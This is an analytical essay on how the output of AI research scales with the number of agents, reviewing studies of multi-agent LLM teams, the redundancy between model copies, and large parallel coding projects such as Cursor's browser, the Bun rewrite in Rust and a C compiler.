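Independent teams did badly partly because nobody chose among their answers. In some research, choosing is easy. Agents trying to shorten a training run can time every program and keep the fastest, so three independent attempts are at least as good as any one of them. The independent design would model that work poorly, but it is a better model of research where wrong results look much like right ones and somebody has to spend time telling them apart. Checking then takes more labour as the team produces more,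 and if one orchestrator does all of it, larger teams will eventually wait for the orchestrator.

### Turns and messages in larger teams

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the total number of turns a team takes on a task, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Here n is the number of agents. For a large team, doubling n multiplies the total number of turns by 3.3, so each agent takes 1.65 times as many. The curve predicts a total of 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If turns measure time and agents take them simultaneously, a team of ten would be slower than a single agent, because each member would take about 16 turns on a task that one agent finishes in 7.

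The curve is limited evidence about the effect of team size. The researchers fitted it to averages for designs with one to four agents, and the three-agent designs alone range from 11.4 turns without communication to 26.1 with debate. Much of the steep rise therefore comes from differences in how much discussion the designs require. The number of messages did not rise in the same way, since the decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams all sent about 11 per task. Success levelled off at roughly 0.4 messages per turn.

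Estimating λ from this overhead requires knowing whether it grows with the length of the task. A decentralised team used 18.9 more turns in total than a single agent on tasks that take one agent 7.2. If getting organised takes those 18.9 turns regardless of task length, three agents would need about 340 turns each on a task that takes one agent 1,000. That is 2.9 times as fast and gives an exponent of 0.98. If the overhead instead grows in proportion to the work, the same team would need about 1,200 turns each and would be slower than the single agent at any task length. All six benchmarks consist of short tasks, so they can't distinguish the two cases. Research projects lasting weeks could fall anywhere between them.

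In one smaller experiment, the researchers did vary the number of agents, running Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in teams of one, three, five, seven and nine. Flash, the weaker model, did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With the stronger model, decentralised teams peaked earlier and centralised teams gained little beyond five. The early peak doesn't fit a constant exponent, under which adding agents never lowers performance. It looks more like the case in which every agent has to communicate with every other, although a fixed budget that leaves each agent less for reasoning would also produce a peak.

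### The 45% threshold

The finding most relevant to forecasts is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark. It comes from a regression with 20 coefficients that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general capability, the number of tools in the task, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The coefficient on team size is positive (0.040), but the coefficient on the product of team size and the single agent's score is negative (−0.236). Adding agents therefore raises the predicted score only if the single agent's score is less than 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, standard deviations above average. The researchers convert this to a score of about 45%.

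That number is much less certain than it sounds. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is also in doubt. It is significant if all 260 configurations count as separate evidence (p = 0.004), but not after allowing for the similarity between configurations from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The researchers still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient on the single agent's score remains significant under the stricter test. But that coefficient is positive, which means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. This is uncontroversial, and it doesn't show that teams lose their advantage.

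They support the threshold with a second test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). The published scores reproduce that figure if a team counts as helping when the best of the four team designs beats the single agent. If the average of the four designs is used instead, the threshold is right in 13 cases. Each score rests on 20 tasks and is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. An agent that gets lucky on its 20 tasks is more likely to land above the threshold, and its teams will look worse by comparison even if teamwork makes no difference. An experimenter could remove this bias by using one set of runs to measure the single agent's score and a fresh set to compare it with the teams.

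The regression as a whole predicts well within the benchmarks it was fitted to and poorly outside them. It picks the best design for 87% of the configurations that the researchers held back, compared with 20% by chance and 54% using model capability alone. But it explains only 37% of the variation in scores, and a version with just model capability, tools and team size explains 36%, so the coordination measures add very little. It also predicts scores poorly on a benchmark that the researchers left out of the fitting. When they tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, its predictions were off by 7.7 percentage points on average. It ranked the hybrid design first for all three, with a predicted score of 56%, but the hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and other designs beat them each time. In the peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*,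 Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) accordingly call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

### Better models and harder problems

On a fixed set of tasks, saturation would make teams less useful as models improve. With an orchestrator, GPT-5 nano, the weakest OpenAI model in the study, rose from 5% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% to 70%. If AI research worked like this, λ would fall as the software improved, at the same time as companies became able to run many more copies. Davidson and Houlden's model holds λ constant, but a fall to 0.5 would be enough to stop the acceleration in the model.

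Whether research works like this depends on whether what matters is the model's ability or how difficult the task is for that model. The three newer models have the same score on an index of general capability, but GPT-5.2 solved 45% of BrowseComp-Plus alone and its best team improved on that by 7%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 36% alone and its best team improved on that by 39%. Difficulty therefore seems to matter more. Researchers move on to harder problems when the old ones become easy, and a problem at the frontier is by definition one that a single agent does not yet reliably solve, so research might stay below the threshold indefinitely. Kim and Liu concluded from the first version of the study that smarter models increase the need for teams. That is compatible with the later title if their conclusion concerns hard new tasks and the title concerns tasks that models have mastered.

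The ceiling on benchmark scores could also cause much of the saturation, and research has no such ceiling. An experimenter could test this by giving teams the NanoGPT speedrun twice, once starting from an old, slow record and once from a recent one that is hard to beat. If teams cut the time by the same proportion from both starting points, the saturation on benchmarks probably comes from the ceiling.

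The tasks are all shorter than open-ended research and give agents less freedom to choose what to work on. The finance questions, for example, take an expert 15 to 30 minutes and have known answers. Kim and colleagues also did not tune the prompts for individual models, and newer systems may cooperate better. According to Understanding AI, in *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, and in September 2026 it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long a hundred agents would have taken, so the result can't be used to estimate an exponent. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mainly make work faster and do much less to help solve harder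 problems. If he is right, extra agents improve benchmark scores less than they improve speed, and a study that timed its teams could find a higher exponent than the scores of Kim and colleagues suggest.

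## How much copies of one model repeat each other

Copies of a model share their training, so a larger team may mostly repeat itself. Three agents that give the same answer accomplish no more than one would. Kim and colleagues compared ways of organising a small team. Two papers from June 2026 instead keep the organisation fixed and add copies of one model, up to 30 in one paper and up to eight in the other.

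### The effective number of agents

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago. A pollster who interviews ten members of one household learns less than a pollster who interviews ten strangers, because relatives tend to think alike. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published what became the standard correction. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), then N answers contain as much information as

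N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent is right with probability p, the share of right answers among N independent agents has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because each answer now tends to move with the N − 1 others. N_eff is the number of independent agents whose average would vary by the same amount.

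At ρ = 0.1, ten agents count as 5.3 independent agents and a hundred count as 9.2. The limit is 1/ρ, so no team at this ρ counts as more than 10. If a team's pace of research is proportional to its effective number of agents, the local exponent on team size is 0.47 for a team of ten and 0.08 for a team of a hundred.

This curve has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of the share of work that agents must do in sequence. Finishing times alone therefore can't show whether the agents repeat each other or wait for each other. An experimenter could test this by replacing half the copies with a different model of similar ability. That should reduce repetition without changing which steps depend on which, so a faster finish would point to redundancy. The experimenter could also check the agents' answers for repetition.

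### Thirty agents on the same question

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared the answers directly. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who reported in 1913 that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna fit a power law to his data in which the total pull of N people grows as N^0.55, so eight people together pull about as hard as three would separately. They use only the shape of the curve and do not claim that agents slack off as people do.

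The main experiments use three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, in teams of up to 30 agents. The agents answer 724 hard multiple-choice general knowledge questions (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), and 1,017 arithmetic word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each agent answers alone, then revises twice, and the team's answer is the most common one. In the debate condition, agents read everyone else's answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent sees only its own previous answer, presented as if a colleague had written it. In the noise condition, each agent sees answers to unrelated questions.

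The researchers measure redundancy at two levels. For the diversity of answers, they calculate how many equally common answers would produce the same spread. Thirty identical answers count as one, and an even split between two answers counts as two. For correctness, they calculate how strongly one agent's being right predicts that another is right, and put that correlation into Kish's formula. At both levels they let the correlation change with team size, as ρ = c × N^(−q), which gives

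N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−q))

with q in place of the paper's β, to avoid confusion with idea difficulty. If q is 0, the correlation is the same at every team size and the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If q is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, and for large teams q is the local exponent. At q = 1 or above, it grows in proportion to the team. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is 1/c from the correctness fits, where q was always close to zero.

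| Test | What agents read before revising | c, answers | q, answers | Effective number of answers from 30 agents | Highest effective number, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | everyone's answers | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| MMLU-Hard | their own answer | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| MMLU-Hard | unrelated answers | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| GSM-Hard | everyone's answers | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 1.14 |
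| GSM-Hard | their own answer | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 | 1.39 |
| GSM-Hard | unrelated answers | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 | 1.43 |
| GPQA | everyone's answers | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| GPQA | their own answer | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| GPQA | unrelated answers | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.61 |

A larger team can add new answers only on the arithmetic problems, and only if the agents don't read each other's work. Even then, with c = 0.34 and q = 0.25, a thousand agents would count as about 16, although Bertalanič and Fortuna warn against extending the curve past 30. Most of the extra answers are wrong, which is why the correctness column stays below 1.5.

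The formula fits almost perfectly in all 44 combinations of model, test and condition, but this is weak evidence for it. Whenever the effective number levels off, N_eff/N falls roughly as 1/N, and many formulas would fit that decline closely. Its predictions for larger teams are a better test. When fitted only to Qwen teams of two, three and five, the formula predicted the effective number for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. A power law, the form that a constant λ implies, had an average error of 32%, although it had three parameters to fit to three points.

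Debate did not make agents more accurate than revising their own answers did. On GSM-Hard, a single first attempt was right 10% of the time, compared with 26.4% for 30 debating agents and 28.2% for 30 agents that saw only their own answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain comes from reconsidering an answer, which an agent can do alone. Debate also used 46 times as many input tokens per effective agent. Comparing a team that revises its work with a single agent that doesn't would make the gain from revision look like a gain from teamwork.

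### Agreement because the answer is right

The effective numbers in the table measure something different from Ringelmann's rope-pulling results, which look much better. Agents agree most when they are all correct, so perfect agents would all give the same answer to each question, and their team would have an effective number of 1. On a question with four options, no team can give more than four distinct answers, however many agents it has.

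A good part of the apparent redundancy, especially in stronger models, comes from agents agreeing on correct answers. On GSM-Hard, 30 debating agents had an effective number of 1.79 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.24 with the 32-billion-parameter one. Five debating agents using Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, had an effective number of 1.02. Bertalanič and Fortuna infer that stronger models need fewer debating agents. But Qwen3-8B answers 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly by itself. If it had the same chance of success on every question and spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, even a very large team of completely independent agents would have an effective number of only 1.7, because most of them would give the same correct answer.

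The correctness measure avoids this problem because it adjusts for how often agents are right, but agents' results can still be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone. When Bertalanič and Fortuna remove the effect of shared difficulty on MMLU-Hard, the correlation between 30 Qwen agents is 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after reading unrelated answers. The self-correcting agents saw only their own answers, so their moderate correlation did not come from communication.

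Whether to count correlation caused by shared difficulty depends on the forecast. A research problem too hard for one copy is probably too hard for a thousand, so the extra copies are wasted. But many people also fail at the same hard problems, so the correlation would lower the AI exponent relative to the human one only if it were higher among copies than among human researchers. This study did not test people on the questions, so it cannot make that comparison.

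### Mixing models and cutting messages

If shared training causes the redundancy, a team of different models should be less redundant. Bertalanič and Fortuna built debating teams from equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. Compared with Qwen alone, the fitted c fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, from 0.57 to 0.35 on GSM-Hard and from 0.81 to 0.56 on GPQA, which raises the limit on the effective number to between 1.8 and 2.9. Because q stayed at zero, adding agents to the mixed teams still eventually stops helping, although the abstract describes the result as an escape from the ceiling.

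Even that improvement is doubtful, because Qwen is the most uniform of the three models. The master table shows that 30 copies of Ministral alone had a higher effective number than the mixed team on all three tests (1.39 against 1.34, 2.45 against 2.25, and 1.56 against 1.27). The comparison is rough, because the mixed teams answered only 200 questions per test. The clearest evidence for mixing comes from pairs of agents within the mixed teams. After debate, the average agreement score was 0.82 for two agents from the same family and 0.76 for two from different families, where 1 means that they always agree. The gap was widest on the arithmetic problems, at 0.72 against 0.62.

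Reducing communication had a larger effect on some questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted that each time an agent reads a colleague's answer, a fixed share of the remaining disagreement disappears, so reading one colleague in each of four rounds should have the same effect as reading four in one round. This was approximately true. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, agreement was between 0.48 and 0.54 when agents read two answers in total and between 0.66 and 0.69 when they read twelve.

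When each agent read one colleague's work per round instead of all 29, q on GSM-Hard rose from 0.01 to 0.39, so the number of distinct answers kept growing with team size. On a stricter measure, based on whether pairs of agents agree and less sensitive to scattered wrong answers, q was 0.17. Reading less hardly helped on MMLU-Hard, where agents agreed almost completely before communicating. A company that wants its agents to explore widely could therefore limit how much they read of each other's work, but this would help only where the agents disagree to begin with.

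### Agents who take turns

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a team's accuracy changes as it grows. The agents take turns adding replies to a shared conversation, each reading everything written so far. After three rounds, the first agent writes the answer. For variety, the model generates a personality, beliefs and expertise for each agent, and the prompt requires the last agent to be aggressive. Li and colleagues tested teams of one to eight agents on 17 questions from each of six MMLU subjects, running the test three times, with a small and a large version of both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5.

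The number of tokens grows with the square of the team size, because every reply requires reading all the earlier ones. In this design a lone agent reads six earlier messages in total and a team of eight reads 300, so eight times the agents do 50 times the reading. Adding agents can't save time, because they take turns one after another, and a lone agent takes four turns while a team of eight takes 25. The study therefore can't give a value for λ, but it tests whether more copies reach better answers.

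The small models' accuracy fell as agents were added. Li and colleagues report that the large models' accuracy rose up to a best team size and then fell. They found the same pattern when they padded the conversation with filler text so that every team read the same amount, and again when Llama agents debated in AutoGen, a widely used framework for agent conversations. The table gives the scores and best team sizes they report in the text.

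| Subject | Llama-3.1-70B, one agent | Llama-3.1-70B, eight agents | Best size, Llama taking turns | Best size, Qwen2.5-72B with padding | Best size, Llama in AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 52.9% | 25.5% | 1 | 4 (72.5%) | 4 or 5 (75.0%) |
| Formal logic | 58.8% | 25.5% | 1 | – | – |
| Computer science | 56.9% | 27.5% | 1 | – | – |
| Philosophy | 94.1% | 74.5% | 1 | 4 or 6 (98.0%) | 2 (94.1%) |
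| Physics | – | – | 7 (51.0%) | 3 to 6 (72.5%) | 5 (70.6%) |

The main text reports a 27.45% drop in logical reasoning for Llama-3.1-70B. The appendix shows that this is a drop in percentage points on abstract algebra, where accuracy fell from 52.94% with one agent to 25.49% with eight, a relative loss of just over half. Accuracy on formal logic fell further, by 33.33 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so eight agents did about as well as guessing on both subjects.

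These scores are imprecise because each is based on 51 answers to 17 questions. The drop in abstract algebra is about three standard errors if the answers are independent, but only 1.7 if repeating a question adds no information. The evidence that scores rise before they fall is even weaker. Llama agents taking turns show no rise in four of the five subjects in the table, and Qwen's decline on abstract algebra from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. For Llama on physics, the paper gives the best group size as seven agents in one place and four in another.

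One transcript shows how a group can do worse than its members. Three agents had to find every root of the polynomial x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x modulo 5, which requires checking only the numbers 0 to 4. They correctly found that 0 is a root and 1 is not. One agent then tested 2 using a different polynomial, and the other two accepted the result. Nobody tested 3 or 4, and the group answered that 0 was the only root, missing 4. Copies that share the habits behind a mistake are poor at catching it, but in this case accepting another agent's result did as much damage.

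### From answers to research ideas

Agreement between agents is often a good sign on a closed question, which has one right answer, but in research it often means duplicated work. Kish's formula is also meant for averaging opinions, whereas researchers often try many ideas and keep the best.

Correlation does much less harm to a search of that kind. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of 0.1, the best of 100 ideas is 2.38 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.51 if the ideas were independent. About 70 independent ideas would do equally well, while the formula gives only 9.2. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of 100 is as good as the best of four or five independent ideas, and the formula gives 1.2. Redundancy therefore does less harm in research where a reliable test can pick out the best idea than where agents have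 to judge results by discussion.

Programming lies somewhere between the two kinds of task. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a small pilot on 30 coding problems in which ten Qwen agents each revised only their own code. The agents produced the equivalent of 3.7 different programs but only 1.2 different outcomes, judged by which tests the programs passed. Counting how differently agents express their ideas can therefore overstate how much their results differ.

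*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a team of agents discussed a topic and wrote one proposal, with 50 sessions per topic for each setting. The researchers measured how many distinct ideas the proposals contained, using a score that agreed with expert judgments in 87% of comparisons. The score divided by team size fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as teams grew from three agents to seven.

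Most of that fall comes from dividing by a larger team size, since each session produces one proposal however many agents take part. Multiplying by team size gives 3.1 distinct ideas for teams of three and 3.3 for teams of seven. Larger discussion groups therefore barely widened the range of proposals, with an exponent of about 0.07. Seven agents writing separate proposals might produce more variety.

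How the teams were organised mattered more than their size. Groups in which every agent played an early-career researcher scored 8.1, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.7. The experts' proposals were slightly better, rated 8.5 out of 10 for quality against 7.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that the way agents interact causes most of the loss of diversity. If they are right, a measured exponent for idea generation depends on how the agents are organised as much as on the model.

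Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compared scientific hypotheses from 12 frontier models. Ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. If the number of distinct hypotheses grows as a power of the number generated, these results give exponents of 0.46 and 0.56 between one hypothesis and ten. If the redundancy instead followed Kish's formula, the number of distinct hypotheses could not exceed 3.7 for one model or 5.1 for different models, and going from ten hypotheses to a hundred would add only 0.7 of a distinct hypothesis for the single model. Bisht and colleagues attribute the redundancy to the last stage of training, in which developers adjust models towards answers that people prefer. Models from different companies go through similar training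 on similar text, which would explain why mixing them helps so little.

Other evidence links variety to results. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), agents do quantitative finance research by proposing and testing signals over several rounds. The average correlation between signals that the same model proposed in the same round was 0.31 and 0.37 for two GPT models, and 0.54 and 0.62 for two others. Across 28 runs, those with less similar proposals tended to score higher (the rank correlation between similarity and score was −0.43), though this could be partly because the GPT models are better in other ways. Agents also proposed fewer hypotheses in later rounds, a decline that a short experiment would miss. By round six, DeepSeek's model proposed six on average, compared with about 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

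None of these measurements gives the ratio between AI and human exponents, because none includes people's ideas on the same problems. The nearest comparison is in product design, where *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. That supports a lower exponent for copies than for people, at least while copies have the same training and prompts.

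The redundancy may also shrink with training. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, covered the equivalent of 5.2 of seven types of research approach before training for originality and 6.6 afterwards. Seven broad categories are a coarse measure, and covering more of them doesn't mean that a thousand copies would stop proposing the same experiments. But an exponent measured on models trained mainly to give the answers people prefer could be too low for models trained to explore.

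## Teams of agents writing software

Agents that build a program together each write a different part, so they lose less from duplicating each other's answers and more from writing parts that don't fit together. Building software is also closer to the engineering work in AI research than answering exam questions, and its output can be counted, for example as the number of tests a program passes.

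### Brooks's law and the best team size

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the source of Brooks's law, Brooks counted N(N−1)/2 communication paths in a team of N people. A team of 8 has 28 paths and a team of 32 has 496, so quadrupling the team multiplies the paths by almost 18. Beyond some size, the extra communication takes more time than the extra members save.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for that size in teams of agents. The agents worked as product managers, architects, engineers and project managers, and built eight small web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The researchers kept the model and instructions the same and tested ten team sizes from 1 to 32. For each run, they divided the total tokens by the number of agents.

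As the team grew, tokens per agent fell to a minimum and then rose. The minimum came at six agents for a cinema booking system and at about eight for the other seven applications. Wu and colleagues call this the most efficient size, but it does not produce the most output per token, because total tokens kept rising with team size. Eight agents used more tokens to build the shop than one agent did, and each of the eight used fewer than a lone agent only because they shared the job.

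The measurements can be used to estimate speed if we assume that the application is equally good at every team size and that all agents write simultaneously at the same pace. Finishing time is then proportional to tokens per agent, so the local exponent is between 0 and 1 for teams smaller than about eight, zero at about eight, and negative above that. The researchers do not report this result, which follows from the paper's definitions under these assumptions. It overstates the speed of teams, because an engineer waiting for the architect uses time but no tokens.

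The paper plots tokens per agent but doesn't give the values, so estimating exponents at other team sizes requires a model. The table uses invented numbers, chosen so that tokens per agent are lowest with eight agents. Building the application takes 32 units of tokens, and each communication path between agents adds one unit.

| Agents | Paths | Total tokens | Tokens per agent | Speed-up over one agent | Local exponent |
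|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 33 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 6 | 38 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 60 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 16 | 120 | 152 | 9.5 | 3.4 | −0.63 |
| 32 | 496 | 528 | 16.5 | 1.9 | −0.91 |

In this example 32 agents are no faster than two and use 16 times the tokens.

The minimum at eight may come more from the four-role workflow than from the applications. Under the square-root rule in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a task twice as large should have a best team about 1.4 times as large. When the researchers later had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build some of the same applications, the birthday reminder took about 6,600 tokens and a commodity inventory system about 12,700. Yet their best team sizes were 7.9 and 8. Both jobs are also far smaller than the half million tokens that Chan and colleagues equate with a researcher's working day,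 so there was little work to divide.

Brooks's remedy was to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which a few specialists support one person who does the critical work. Wu and colleagues built a version in which a coordinator splits up the application, assigns the parts to specialists and combines the results. The specialists mostly talk to the coordinator, so 32 agents need about 31 communication paths instead of 496.

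The researchers tested this design on five applications. It delivered 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing framework that gives agents roles in a simulated software company. It used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took 136 seconds instead of 24. Compared with Claude Code, it delivered slightly more of the functions (85.7% versus 82.0%) for about the same number of tokens, but took 34% longer, mainly because one application took twice as long. The researchers did not vary the surgical team's size, so nobody knows whether its best size is larger than eight.

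### Two agents against one

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two agents with one on the same amount of work. Each of their 652 tasks consists of two new features for an open-source software library. The features are compatible, but adding them usually requires changing the same code. In the paired condition, each agent writes one feature in its own copy of the code, and the two can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent writes both features.

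Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. These rates give a rough exponent if a pair takes half as long per attempt and failed attempts can be detected and repeated. At a 50% success rate, one agent needs two attempts on average, while a pair at 25% needs four, each half as long. Both take the same time to produce working code, so the exponent from one agent to two is zero. The agents also spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. If messaging makes each paired attempt a quarter longer, the exponent is −0.32.

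Messages helped agents avoid conflicting changes. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the changes conflicted in 29% of cases instead of 52%. But pairs that could send messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. In one failed task, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what they knew about their partner's work, 32% to broken promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

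Some pairs also wrote the same function twice. Successful pairs tended to divide the work by file or line number and confirm the division with each other, but such coordination was rare. Rewording the instructions helped only a little. A manager could instead assign each agent code that no other agent may edit. The benchmark in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) measures whether agents respect such assignments and how much work they waste.

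In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to work. A rate of 68.6% for two features implies 83% for each. At that rate, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests coordination became harder, although with so few tasks each rate is uncertain by at least 13 percentage points either way.

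CooperBench probably shows coordination at close to its worst. Khatua and colleagues chose features likely to conflict, whereas a sensible manager would give two features in the same lines of code to one agent. The agents also worked in separate copies of the code, so neither could see the other's work. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents edit a shared workspace instead. On one task lasting about nine minutes, a language model rated the work of a single agent at 0.544, of two agents who merged their work at the end at 0.456, and of two in the shared workspace at 0.669. Adding a third agent lowered the score to 0.553, so the best team size for this task was two.

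Longer projects give teams more chances to work in parallel. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a lone agent with one that can start subagents to work in parallel on building a whole code repository. On one task, the lone agent averaged 54.1 points in four-hour runs and the agent with subagents averaged 67.9. The agent with subagents was also told to work in parallel. A lone agent given the same instruction averaged 57.6, so the instruction explains at most 3.5 points of the 13.8-point difference.

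After the lone agent's score passed 74, each further 100 rounds of editing and testing added at most 0.7 points, while the agent with subagents kept gaining about 12 points per 100 rounds until it reached 83. If extra labour were the only difference, a round should add about as many points in either setup, so something besides a shortage of labour also held the lone agent back. A target of 80 points would therefore give a very high exponent, perhaps above 1, partly because the lone agent had stalled. An experimenter would have to find out why it stalled before treating the exponent as a measure of returns to labour.

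### Twenty, 64 and hundreds of agents

Human programmers have long used methods such as separate branches, automatic tests and code review to work on the same code at once. Accounts of three projects describe what happened when much larger teams of agents tried similar methods. All three authors worked for companies that sell coding agents, one for Cursor and two for Anthropic. Anthropic bought Bun, the subject of one of the projects, in December 2025.

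Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set out to build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the aim as spending ten times as much on compute to get ten times the "meaningful throughput", which amounts to asking whether the exponent is 1. In the first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of "two or three", according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, or of one to three, according to the later *Towards self-driving codebases*. If these figures refer to the output of agents working without interference, the exponent from 1 to 20 agents was between 0 and 0.37. Agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

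Cursor then split the agents into planners and workers. Planners divided the project into tasks and could appoint other planners for parts of it. Each worker finished one task in its own copy of the code and reported back. Hundreds of workers ran at once, and in a week they made most of the changes to a browser with more than a million lines of code. One agent checked and merged all the work, but hundreds of workers were soon waiting for it, so Lin removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. The coordinator of a surgical team could become the same kind of bottleneck.

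The workers also shared one computer. When hundreds of agents compiled the program at the same time, the disk couldn't keep up. Splitting the program into parts that compile separately made a later run several times faster. A disk bottleneck, like a shortage of experimental compute, lowers the return to extra agents even if they divide the work perfectly. Lin reports that the final system gives "linear scaling of token throughput", meaning that twice as many agents write twice as many tokens. This doesn't show whether the browser improves twice as fast.

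*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with a much clearer goal. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust without changing what it does. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 Claude agents working at once, at a cost of about $165,000.

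The agents began interfering with each other's work within two minutes of starting on all 1,448 source files. One temporarily set aside uncommitted changes in the shared copy of the code, another restored them, and a third discarded everything that had not been saved. Sumner banned the commands responsible and, because the disk was too small to give every agent its own copy, divided the agents among four copies, 16 to each.

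When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow grouped them by file and divided them among 64 agents. The agents worked in groups of four, in which one wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it and one applied their corrections, so only 16 agents were writing fixes at any moment. This overhead is large but proportional to team size, so it slows a team of 64 by the same factor as a team of four and leaves the exponent unchanged. Cursor's single merging agent, by contrast, became a worse bottleneck as the team grew.

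### Many failing tests or one shared bug

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* gives the clearest account of what lets a team divide its work. In this February 2026 project, 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no leader and no way to talk to each other. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, and if two chose the same task, the second had to pick another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

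This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, which is a single program, and all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents "didn't help", which puts the exponent from 1 to 16 agents at about zero for that stage.

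He solved the problem with a new test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the second group, and an agent could narrow it down by moving files from one group to the other. Because each agent worked on different files, each found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed a further search.

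The model and the kernel were the same before and after Carlini added the tool, so the exponent depends on the tools for dividing work as well as on the agents. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Carlini wrote this one himself, so a forecast in which AI systems do all the research has to assume that they can find such ways to divide the work without a person's help.

Cursor had a similar problem for a different reason. At first it required every change to leave the whole program free of errors, so one mistyped name could stop every agent, and many of them rushed to fix the same mistake. Cursor then let a small number of errors remain, expecting another agent to fix them soon, so the others could keep working.

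A simple way to compare stages of these projects is to count the separate pieces of work available for each agent.

| Stage | Agents | Separate pieces | Pieces per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Bun's source files | up to 64 | 1,448 files | 23 |
| Fixing Bun's compiler errors | 64 | about 16,000 errors | 250 |
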